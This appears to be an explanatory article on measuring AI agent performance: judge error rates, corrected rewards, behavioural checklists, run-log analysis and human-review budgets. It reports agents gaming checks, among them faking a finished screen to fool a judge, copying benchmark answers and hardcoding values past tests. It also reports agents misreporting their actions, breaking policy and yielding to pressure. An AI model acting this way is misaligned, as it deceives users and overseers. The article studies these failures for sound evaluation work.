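With the corrected labels, VAGEN's accuracy on this agent rose from 83.1% to 92.9%. It had passed about 50 rollouts that the scripts failed, and roughly two-thirds of those passes were correct. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, precision rose more, from 61.9% to 88.5%. A developer who compared VAGEN only with the scripts would have concluded that more than a third of its passes for that agent were wrong.

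Scripted checks can agree with people more often than a language model judge does. On the part of MobileJudgeBench that comes from AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks with scripted checks, the scripts agreed with people on 94.6% of rollouts, and the simple judge running on GPT-5-mini agreed with people on 92.2%.

### Verdicts as training reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a training run can involve tens of thousands of attempts. A model judge can supply the rewards for tasks that have no checker. Training then optimizes the agent for the judge's verdict, as it did for the game score in CoastRunners, so the agent can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly passes.

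*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested how much the judge's quality matters. The researchers trained the same small agent on AndroidWorld's easy tasks in four separate runs. One run used the scripted checks as the reward, and the other three used the simple judge, each with a different model. The researchers then scored all four agents with the scripted checks, including on harder tasks.

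| Source of reward | Accuracy of the reward | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. But the comparison unfairly favored the scripts because they also determined the final test scores, so an agent that learned their quirks would have scored higher.

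GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were equally accurate as judges, but GPT-5.2 gave fewer false passes. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 as its judge did slightly better, which fits the idea that false passes harm training more than false failures do because they directly reward wrong behaviour. The evidence is weak, since the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

Cui and colleagues also found that agents trained with better judges perform better. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, and its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the judge and to 30.5% with the next best judge.

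### Correcting the reward for the judge's errors

If a developer knows how often a judge is wrong, the reward can allow for it. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, apply this idea to agents on macOS, Windows and Linux. Their judge is a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which sees only the instruction and the last screenshot. The method has five steps:

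1. Set aside some tasks for calibration. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each operating system and kept a third of them for this purpose.
2. Run the agent on these tasks and compare the judge's verdicts with the true results. This gives m, the share of successes that the judge fails, and f, the share of failures that it passes, for each operating system.
3. Work out the judge's average verdict. It is 1 − m for a successful rollout and f for a failed one. If r is the true result, 1 or 0, both cases fit the expression f + (1 − m − f)r.
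4. Solve for r. If v is the judge's verdict, the corrected reward is (v − f) / (1 − m − f).
5. Train the agent on the other tasks with the corrected reward, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO.

With m = 0.15 and f = 0.10, a pass earns (1 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 1.2 and a fail earns (0 − 0.10) / 0.75 ≈ −0.13. A successful rollout earns 1.2 with probability 0.85 and −0.13 with probability 0.15, so its average reward is 1. A failed rollout's average reward is 0. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the errors cancel out over many rollouts.

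The method needs a judge that is better than guessing. If m + f reaches 1, the judge passes failures as often as successes and the formula divides by zero. When m + f is just below 1, the correction magnifies random errors. With m and f both at 0.40, the corrected gap between the rewards for a pass and a fail is five times the raw gap.

Sumyk and Kosovan trained agents with raw and corrected rewards, using either one model for all three operating systems or a separate model for each:

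| Benchmark | Before training | One model, raw | One model, corrected | Separate models, raw | Separate models, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows AgentArena | 33.1% | 38.3% | 40.3% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 38.5% | 39.9% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Corrected rewards did better in every comparison. With separate models, they beat raw rewards by 5.1 points on average and the untrained agent by 12.6. According to the paper's conclusion, raw rewards slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but the reported results show a gain of at least ten points.

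It is less clear that the correction works for the reason given. If the judge's false-positive rate f and false-negative rate m are constant, an agent with a true success rate of s earns an average raw reward of f + (1 − m − f)s. This increases with s, so the agent that does best on raw rewards also does best on corrected ones. The correction only shifts and stretches the reward, and Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this makes no difference to such training on average.

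Correcting the rewards could matter when one model trains on three operating systems and the judge's error rates differ between them, because a success would otherwise count for more on one system than on another. But the average gain in that setting was only 1.6 points, much less than with separate models, where the theory predicts no gain. The larger gain with separate models may come from how PPO handles rewards of different sizes, or from chance differences between training runs. Sumyk and Kosovan report one result per setting, without a margin of error.

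The correction also assumes that the error rates measured before training hold during it, but an agent that learns the judge's weak spots raises f. Suppose an agent truly succeeds 30% of the time but has learned to make the screen look as if the task is finished, raising f from 0.10 to 0.40. The judge passes 53.5% of its rollouts. A developer who still uses the old rates gets an average corrected reward of 0.58, nearly twice the true success rate. To discover the error, the developer needs new human labels on the trained agent's rollouts.

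## Behavioural checklists and the reading of run logs

A rubric's criteria include details of one task, such as the invoice total or the person who should receive the $100, so they can't be reused for other tasks. A behavioural checklist has the same questions for every rollout, such as whether the agent followed the rules and whether it was truthful about what it had done. Some of BEDD's questions for Minecraft raters were general in this way, but others applied to only one task.

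The answers come from the log of the run, which includes everything the agent told the customer.

### Seven questions about one conversation

In an invented example, an online shop accepts exchanges within 30 days, and its agent must state any price difference and get the customer's agreement before charging it. A customer wants to exchange a black desk lamp for a white one and asks when the white one will arrive.

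The agent opens the order, which arrived 12 days ago, and finds a white lamp in stock for $6 more. It enters the exchange, charges $6 to the saved card and turns on text-message alerts for the account. Then it tells the customer that the order is within the 30-day limit, that the exchange cost nothing extra, and that the new lamp will arrive on Thursday.

The database check compares the customer's orders and payments with the expected ones, a white lamp and a $6 charge. Both match, so the rollout passes.

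| Question | Answer | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent see evidence for every fact it stated? | No | No record it opened gives a delivery date |
| Did it describe the rules correctly? | Yes | The limit is 30 days |
| Did it obey the rules? | No | It charged $6 without asking |
| Did it do what the customer wanted? | Yes | It ordered the white lamp |
| Did it leave everything else alone? | No | It switched on text alerts |
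| Did it answer every question? | Yes | It gave a delivery day |
| Did it report truthfully what it did? | No | It charged $6 and denied any extra cost |

The delivery day was invented, but the answer to the sixth question is still yes because the first question already covers that. None of the questions mentions a lamp, so an evaluator could use all seven on a rollout about a cancelled flight.

### Successes that broke the rules

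Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, built a method called procedure-aware evaluation around a similar list. In March 2026 they published results for three models on tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark where an agent that does nothing can pass some tasks. The method has four axes:

- **Utility** is whether the agent completed the task, according to the benchmark's own check.
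- **Efficiency** covers turns, time, tokens and tool calls, and whether any of the calls were redundant.
- **Interaction quality** covers how much the user had to write and how long the agent's replies were. It also covers whether the agent respected the user's wishes, answered their questions, kept a proper tone and protected personal data.
- **Procedural integrity** asks whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it did what it claimed to have done, and whether the data it quoted matched the records.

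Six of the yes/no answers form a gate. They are the four on integrity and the two on the user's wishes and questions. With each answer scored as 1 or 0,

gated success = success × (product of the six answers)

A single 0 turns a success into a failure. Efficiency is not part of the gate, so a slow agent can still pass. Cao and colleagues left out tone and data protection because all three models had perfect scores on them.

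OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the rollouts, with four attempts per task. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model and domain | Success rate | After the gate | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
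| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral has a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi but a clearly lower one after the gate. The gate lowers consistency even more. GPT-5 passed 58% of retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% without a violation, which was the best result of any model in either domain.

In one rollout that was removed from the successes, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked her up and saw that her membership was "regular". When she insisted, it transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The rollout had passed because the database was unchanged, as expected. But the colleague would probably have trusted the summary and given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

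Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the gate had removed and agreed with the judge on 124, so nearly all the removals were justified, at least by the standard of the six questions. They did not check whether the judge had missed violations in the successes it kept, so the gated rates may still be too high. GPT-5's could be the most inflated, if the model tends to miss its own mistakes.

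### Answers that the agent never checked

Tasks that ask for information or a recommendation often have no policy to break. The risk is that the agent gives a plausible answer from memory. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, studied this with 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. For each task, people wrote down what an agent would have to see on screen to justify an answer. These evidence checks differ between tasks, but the judge then settles the same three questions for every rollout:

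1. Does the answer complete the task? If not, the rollout is a task failure.
2. Did the agent see the required evidence? If not, it is a hallucinated success.
3. Does the evidence support the main claims in the answer? If not, it is a claim-ungrounded success, and if so, a true success.

In one task, a user with five years in finance and no technical background wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate on Coursera. The agent waited on the home page for two steps, then recommended Google's certificate without searching or opening a course. Its long answer described the curriculum and explained why the certificate suited someone from finance. A card on the home page showed the certificate's title and provider, but nothing on screen indicated that it was for beginners, which was the user's main requirement, so this was a hallucinated success.

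An agent can also look at the right evidence and claim more than it supports. Asked to find a family-friendly recreation area from its photos, one agent opened the photos and then described a child playing in the sand, a detail that the human annotators did not accept as supported.

The table combines the published English and Korean results for the three commercial models.

| Model | Task failure | Hallucinated success | Claim-ungrounded success | True success |
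|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.8% | 12.7% | 21.8% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.1% | 29.1% | 15.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.1% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 35.0% |

Claude leads GPT-5.4 on task success, 75.9% to 60.9%, but GPT-5.4 is ahead by seven tasks on true success. The two kinds of unsupported success also need different fixes. Claude's agent more often needed to look before answering, whereas Gemini's more often needed to stop adding details to what it had seen. Nam and colleagues tried telling the Gemini agent not to use its own knowledge, but its true success rate on the English tasks fell from 55.7% to 48.6%.

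The judge, an open Qwen model, chose the same label as people, out of four options, on 115 of 126 rollouts (a kappa of 0.86). It disagreed with them on one rollout about task success, on three about whether the agent had seen the evidence, and on nine about whether the evidence supported the claims. Most disagreements were on tasks that depended on pictures or icons. These figures compare people with a model, so they don't show whether people also disagree with each other more about grounding than about success.

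Some of the judge's errors occur because it first turns every screenshot into text and then reads only the text. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's claims about a table's round top and slim legs, but the written description left those details out, and all three models that Nam and colleagues tried as judges got the verdict wrong. However, giving the judge the screenshots directly reduced its agreement with people from between 89% and 97%, depending on the length of the rollout, to between 58% and 72%.

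### Searching thousands of logs

Evaluators don't always know in advance which behaviour to ask about. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that they should keep and study a full record of each run. It has three parts:

- the inputs, meaning the instructions, the tools and any limits on steps or cost
- the execution, meaning each output from the model, its reasoning if available, each tool call, and the result or error that came back
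- the outputs, meaning the agent's submission together with the grader's criteria and decision

Missing pieces limit what anyone can conclude. A reader can't tell whether an agent cheated without seeing the instructions it had.

The largest example is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). The team built HAL to run agents on many benchmarks with the same software. They ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and recorded every model call. They searched the logs with Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for a behaviour that the user describes. They started with a simple question, refined it into a written decision procedure, and had GPT-5 apply that procedure to each log.

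Their questions fell into the same six categories on every benchmark: breaking instructions, failing to use a tool properly, correcting an error, verifying a result, meeting an obstacle in the test environment, and cheating. The definitions varied between benchmarks, so the rates aren't comparable. For example, an "environmental barrier" on AssistantBench is a crashed browser, while on tau-bench it is a simulated customer who strays from the script.

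The searches turned up several things that the scores had hidden:

- On AssistantBench, whose tasks require research on the web, agents found the benchmark's own answers online in eight cases.
- On tests of scientific programming, some agents wrote plausible values into the code to get past the checks.
- On tau-bench, an agent paid for a flight with the wrong credit card.
- The example conversations in tau-bench's official "few-shot" agent included real test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard the results.

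People checked samples of the flagged logs for three of the questions and confirmed 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags they checked. Kapoor and colleagues explain that confirming a flag is much easier than finding a behaviour the search missed in a long log. The eight known cases of copied answers are therefore a minimum.

The next step is to compare how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, agents made at least one tool error in 98% of failed runs and in every successful one, so such errors can't explain the failures. On AssistantBench, an environmental barrier appeared in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. Most of that difference comes from the definition, which counted a barrier only if the agent had given no final answer, and a run without an answer can hardly succeed.

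### Half of tau-bench's airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues then used logs to check whether tau-bench's airline tasks were fair to the agents. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. They had two models read the logs of failed runs, along with the policy and the answer key, and judge whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Finally, they examined each task themselves.

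They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy; in eight, the instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading was wrong. Across 13 agents, removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks passed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original figure was 48% below the corrected one, hence their claim that the benchmark under-elicited performance by nearly 50%.

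The agents' behaviour was the same, and only the set of tasks changed. An average of 20.8% over all 50 tasks and 40.0% over the 25 sound ones implies an average of 1.6% over the 25 faulty ones. Removing tasks that agents fail raises any score, so the higher score is meaningful only if the faults are real. A separate review at Amazon supports most of them. It flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 counted as faulty here, and the two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (kappa = 0.64).

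The models were less accurate than the people. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 with real faults, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Their flags were useful for narrowing the search, but discarding every task GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 sound ones.

This study and the one by Cao and colleagues pull tau-bench's scores in opposite directions because one re-examined failures and the other successes.

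Kirgis and colleagues also measured how often agents gave in to customers who pressed them to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Only 13 of the 25 sound tasks included such a customer, so logs from the other 12 can't show how an agent would behave under pressure.

The alternative is to create the situation deliberately. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) did this for reinforcement learning agents in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. Each test, modelled on the unit tests of software engineering, put the agent in an unusual state of the game, or with a partner who behaved unusually, and checked whether it reacted sensibly. The tests revealed effects of three training methods that mostly did not show up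 in the average reward. A tester still has to think of the situations to test, and reading logs is a good way to find them.

### Labelling every step

A checklist for the whole rollout shows that something went wrong but may not show where. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. The subgoals are specific to each task, but annotators answered the same four questions about every step of a rollout: which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

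Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. A reviewer labelled the same steps independently before comparing work with the annotator, and their agreement was very high. The best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about 82 cents per task. The last two columns show F1 scores against the annotators' final labels, averaged over the yes and no answers so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

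| Question about each step | Kappa between people | F1, human reviewer | F1, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 0.99 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is it possible? | 0.85 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 0.87 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 0.94 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model is nearly as good as a person at identifying what the agent was trying to do and whether it finished. It is much worse at detecting impossible subgoals. People marked 15.3% of steps as aimed at an impossible subgoal, and the model marked 5.1%, so it can have found at most a third of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that whether a subgoal is impossible is partly subjective. For example, a menu option may seem not to exist until somebody opens the right submenu.

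Over a whole rollout, the judge agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a human reviewer. This is accurate enough to locate most failures. The benchmark's headline metric is less reliable, because it counts a task only if the agent completed every possible subgoal. If each task had nine subgoals and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would make at least one mistake on about 40% of tasks. The real share is probably lower, since one misjudged subgoal tends to affect the next.

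Step labels also show wasted effort. Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions that had nothing to do with its goal. It gave up on impossible subgoals after 9.5 steps on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept trying for 39.8.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, go further and grade the quality of each turn. A model judge gives scores from 0 to 1 for goal alignment (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and verification of results (v), and combines them as

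turn score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

A turn that serves no relevant goal scores zero, however efficient it was. The judge works from 12,541 written descriptions of good and bad behaviour on the benchmark's 320 tasks, so it applies the four general dimensions using standards specific to each task. A rollout passes only if both its result and its process score well enough. Wu and colleagues report that this rule filters out 21.2% of "lucky passes".

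Four judge models gave process scores with an average pairwise correlation of 0.81, so the scores don't depend heavily on the choice of judge, though a stricter judge would still pass fewer rollouts. The correlation also doesn't show whether people would agree with the judges about which passes were lucky.

### When an unusual route is a good one

Process checks can penalise an agent for doing a task well by a method nobody expected. In *EVIDENT*, a user asked whether any storm warnings were active for Oklahoma City. The agent used the weather site's search box and correctly answered that there were none. The human annotator accepted this, but two of the three judge models marked it as a failure because the agent hadn't opened the city's alerts page.

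Nam and colleagues had tried to prevent such mistakes. Their evidence checks list the facts an agent must see rather than the pages it must visit, and two annotators working separately wrote equivalent checks for 48 of 50 tasks. But the judges in the Oklahoma case added a requirement of their own. ClawTrack is more prone to these mistakes because it scores efficiency and gives no credit for a turn that looks irrelevant, even though an agent exploring an unfamiliar system may need several such turns.

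Checks of the final state have the same weakness. In one tau-bench rollout that Cao and colleagues describe, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules didn't allow her to cancel. The agent correctly refused and offered her a new flight, which the policy permits. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The rollout passed only because any new booking would have changed the database and failed the check, and none was made.

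Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, in reply to people who would drop process checks altogether on the principle that "a win is a win". An agent that copies a bug fix from the project's later history passes the test, but it can't do the same for a new bug, because nobody has written the fix yet. That is a strong reason to read the logs, though not to fail every rollout that took an odd path.

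A common compromise is to let only rule violations cancel a success and to report everything else separately. The gate in *Beyond Task Completion* covers more than rule violations, and it treats all violations alike. One Mistral agent charged a customer $209 after she had agreed to $69. A Kimi agent said that basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that customers can pay for a better cabin. The gate cancelled both successes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest weighting violations by risk.

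Based on their case counts, a narrower gate that cancelled a success only for actions that broke the policy would remove about 11% of GPT-5's airline successes instead of 27%, 15% of Kimi's instead of 38%, and 29% of Mistral's instead of 78%. Most of the removed successes would return, though Mistral would still lose the largest share.

But that gate is too narrow if it ignores false statements. In the Gold member case, the harm came from what the agent told its colleague. A better gate would fail a rollout when the agent breaks a stated rule or says something false that somebody is likely to act on. In the desk lamp example, either charging the customer without asking or later denying the charge would be enough to fail the rollout. If the agent had only searched the catalogue three times before finding the white lamp, it should still pass, but with a lower efficiency score.

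## Spending a limited budget of human judgements

Evaluators test checkers, model judges and behavioural gates against human verdicts, but few can pay people to read every rollout. A common compromise is to have a cheap method score every rollout and people review a sample. The reviews can correct the method's scores if the evaluator picks the right rollouts to review.

### What a verdict costs

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human comparisons to cost about $100 per submission across four Minecraft tasks. For the 2022 competition, Milani and colleagues spent $14,849 and kept 3,049 comparisons, or $4.87 per comparison kept. They paid workers $3.75 per comparison, expecting each to take 15 minutes, but workers needed only a little over five.

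Wang and colleagues collected step labels for 305 rollouts for OSWorld-Pro, which took more than 5,000 person-hours. Model judges labelled the same steps for between $9.53 and $249.60 in total. The table also includes the published figures for expert review from GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

| Judgement | Human time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One BASALT submission, four tasks (planned, 2021) | – | about $100 |
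| Comparison of two Minecraft videos (2022) | 5.4 minutes | $4.87 |
| One rating of a freelance project (2025) | 11.4 minutes | – |
| Expert's first assessment of a GDPval result (2025) | 109 minutes | $86 |
| People labelling every step of a computer rollout (2026) | over 16 hours | – |
| A model labelling every step of a computer rollout (2026) | none | $0.03 to $0.82 |

A cheaper model judge can be better value. GPT-5.6 Luna, at its highest reasoning setting, agreed with people on 91.2% of subgoals for about 5 cents a rollout, while GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on 94.1% for 82 cents.

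### Correcting a score when the error rates are known

The formula that corrected the best score on MM-ToolSandBox works for any judge whose error rates are known:

s = (o − f) / (1 − m − f)

Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. If a judge passes 60% of rollouts (o = 0.60), and it passes 20% of failures (f = 0.20) and fails 10% of successes (m = 0.10), then

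s = (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

Subtracting f removes the 20% that even an agent that never succeeds would score, and dividing by 0.70 undoes the shrinking of real differences.

In practice people have to estimate f and m by labelling some rollouts, and those estimates are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give a standard error that includes this uncertainty. For n judged rollouts, a labelled successes and b labelled failures, it is

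√[ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − s)² f(1 − f)/b + s² m(1 − m)/a ] / (1 − m − f)

In the example, with 1,000 judged rollouts and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.041. If people had reviewed 200 random rollouts and ignored the judge, the standard error would have been 0.035. The correction removed the bias, but using the judge made the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues found the same thing with real judges. They tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and none was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test. By their formula, if m and f are equal, both must be below about 15% for the judge to help when the agent succeeds half the time, and below about 7% when it succeeds 10% of the time.

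### When the correction makes things worse

As with training rewards, the correction magnifies errors when m + f is close to 1. With a denominator of 0.10, a two-point error becomes a 20-point one. The formula can also give a negative success rate, as it does when the observed rate is 15% and f = 0.20. The usual remedy is to report zero.

A judge's error rates can also differ between agents, which is harder to notice. Suppose the judge passes 60% of rollouts from each of two agents, but wrongly passes 20% of the first agent's failures and 35% of the second's. If it also wrongly fails 10% of each agent's successes (m = 0.10), the true success rates are 57% and 45%. A developer who measured f only on the first agent and used it for both would estimate 57% for each.

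*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case, using two small models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at grading Qwen's answers (1 − m − f = 0.38) and nearly useless on Gemma's (0.09). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3, so the correction made the wrong ranking look certain. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

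Fiedler recommends publishing 1 − m − f for each model, along with the difference between models and its margin of error. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference was within its margin of error, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically level.

### Reviewing both passes and fails

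A developer who wants the success rate of one agent doesn't need m and f at all. Suppose a judge passes 600 of 1,000 rollouts. People review 100 of the passes, chosen at random, and find that 80 are real successes. They also review 100 of the 400 fails and find that 12 are really successes. The estimated success rate is

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.528

and its standard error is

√(0.6² × 0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.4² × 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.027

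If people had reviewed 200 rollouts drawn at random from the whole set, without using the judge's verdicts, the standard error would have been about 0.035. Matching the audit's standard error would have taken about 335 such reviews. The judge helps because it sorts the rollouts into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed, and a small sample gives a good estimate of the success rate when most outcomes in a group are the same.

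The standard error of 0.027 is calculated by treating the 60% pass rate as exact. For estimating how the agent would do on new tasks of the same sort, the 1,000 rollouts are only a sample, and the standard error rises to about 0.029. Reviewing 130 passes and 70 fails instead of an even split would have lowered the 0.027 only to 0.026.

It is tempting to review only the passes, since those are the results a developer wants to announce, or only the fails, since those attract complaints. Either way, one kind of error stays unmeasured:

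| What people review | What they learn | Success rate if the other verdicts are all right | Success rates still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only | About 480 of the 600 passes are real | 48.0% | 48% to 88% |
| Fails only | About 48 of the 400 fails are really successes | 64.8% | 4.8% to 64.8% |
| Both | Both of these | – | 52.8%, plus or minus sampling error |

Two hundred reviews are enough to describe one agent but not to distinguish between agents that perform similarly. If two agents each get an audit like this one, the difference between them has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a gap of less than about 7.5 points could be due to chance.

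The audit's results also apply only to the agent whose rollouts people reviewed. In the example, the judge passes about 25% of failures and misses about 9% of successes. If it had the same error rates on an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, only about 47% of the passes would be real, not 80%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, methods that reuse such shares for a new agent become biased when the success rate changes, while the error-rate correction stays right as long as m and f don't change. A new agent therefore needs new reviews, but a developer can run a new judge on the rollouts that people have already labelled, as Fiedler points out.

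### Prediction-powered inference

The audit relies on the judge giving a plain pass or fail. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, also works with other cheap scores, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1. People review a random sample, and the estimate is

H + λ(U − R)

Here H is the average human score on the reviewed rollouts, R is the judge's average on those same rollouts, and U is the judge's average on the rest. λ sets how much weight the judge's scores get, and at λ = 0 they have no effect on the estimate. This formula rearranges the one in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026).

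Say people review 200 randomly chosen rollouts out of 1,000 and find that 55% succeeded. The judge had passed 64% of those 200 but 59% of the other 800. The sample seems to contain a higher share of successful rollouts than the rest, so 55% is probably a little high. With λ = 0.54, the adjusted estimate is 0.55 + 0.54 × (0.59 − 0.64) ≈ 0.523.

A judge that is too generous doesn't bias the result, because its generosity raises U and R equally and cancels out. This is true for any λ fixed in advance, and the best λ makes the estimate at least as precise as human reviews alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best λ for pass/fail verdicts. It is the difference between the share of real successes among passes and the share among fails, multiplied by the fraction of rollouts that nobody reviewed, here (0.80 − 0.12) × 0.8 ≈ 0.54.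 The paper also derives the most precise estimate possible from such data, which replaces each of the judge's verdicts with the share of real successes that people found among rollouts with that verdict. This is the same arithmetic as the two-sided audit.

The method requires the rollouts that people review to be chosen at random. If people review the ones that look suspicious instead, H, R and U no longer describe comparable groups. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on evaluation with these methods assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people judge. BASALT's organisers broke this assumption by choosing the most informative pairings as they went along. The 2026 paper develops a version of the method for rankings built this way.

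### How much human work a judge saves

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures the saving as an effective sample size, which is the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval without the judge. For planning, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between its scores and human scores. The rule becomes unreliable with fewer than 20 labels.

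Because of the square, a weak judge is nearly useless. The table shows the rule for an agent that succeeds half the time and a judge that errs equally often in both directions, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge.

| Judge's error rate | Reduction in human reviews | Reviews needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 38 |
| 10% | 64% | 72 |
| 20% | 36% | 128 |
| 30% | 16% | 168 |
| 40% | 4% | 192 |

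Models that judge chatbots are often near the bottom of this table. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons between chatbots, which suggests a saving of about 13% in human judgements. To address this, the paper trains a classifier to predict which of the judge's verdicts people would agree with, and uses those predictions to filter the verdicts.

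Chen and colleagues tried the methods on three pairs of chatbots, using human votes for 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 per pair. The error-rate correction gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which cover most of the possible range. Prediction-powered inference with a tuned λ gave much narrower intervals, 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But the human votes alone would have given intervals roughly 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so there is no sign that the judges saved any human work.

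Judges seem likely to save more human reviews on rollouts, where they agree with people more often. On the 100 rollouts that three experts labelled for MM-ToolSandBox, the judge's R² of about 0.53 would roughly halve the number of human reviews needed. The best judge of phone agents, with a kappa of 0.82, would cut it by about two-thirds. These estimates come from agreement rates on agents the judges had been tested on, and the real reductions could be smaller.

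Whether to pay for a better judge depends on what the human reviews cost. Suppose a judge with an error rate of 10% instead of 20% costs 77 cents more per rollout, the price difference between the two GPT-5.6 judges above. For 1,000 rollouts, it costs $770 more and saves 56 reviews. At GDPval's $86 per assessment, those reviews would cost about $4,800. If each review cost $4.87, the price of a Minecraft comparison, they would cost $273, and the cheaper judge would be the better choice.

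### How many raters per rollout

Human raters also make mistakes, so an evaluator with money for 300 verdicts can either have 300 rollouts judged once each or have fewer rollouts judged several times each. Suppose the agent truly succeeds on 30% of rollouts and each rater is wrong 10% of the time, independently and in either direction. The last column combines the bias from rater mistakes with the sampling error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

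| Use of 300 verdicts | Rollouts covered | Expected score | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 300 | 34.0% | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Three raters, majority vote | 100 | 31.1% | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Two raters, and a third if they disagree | 138 | 31.1% | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| One rater, corrected for known error rates | 300 | 30.0% | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A third rater is needed only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third vote can't change the majority. Calling the third rater only then gives the same verdicts as always using three, for 27% less money.

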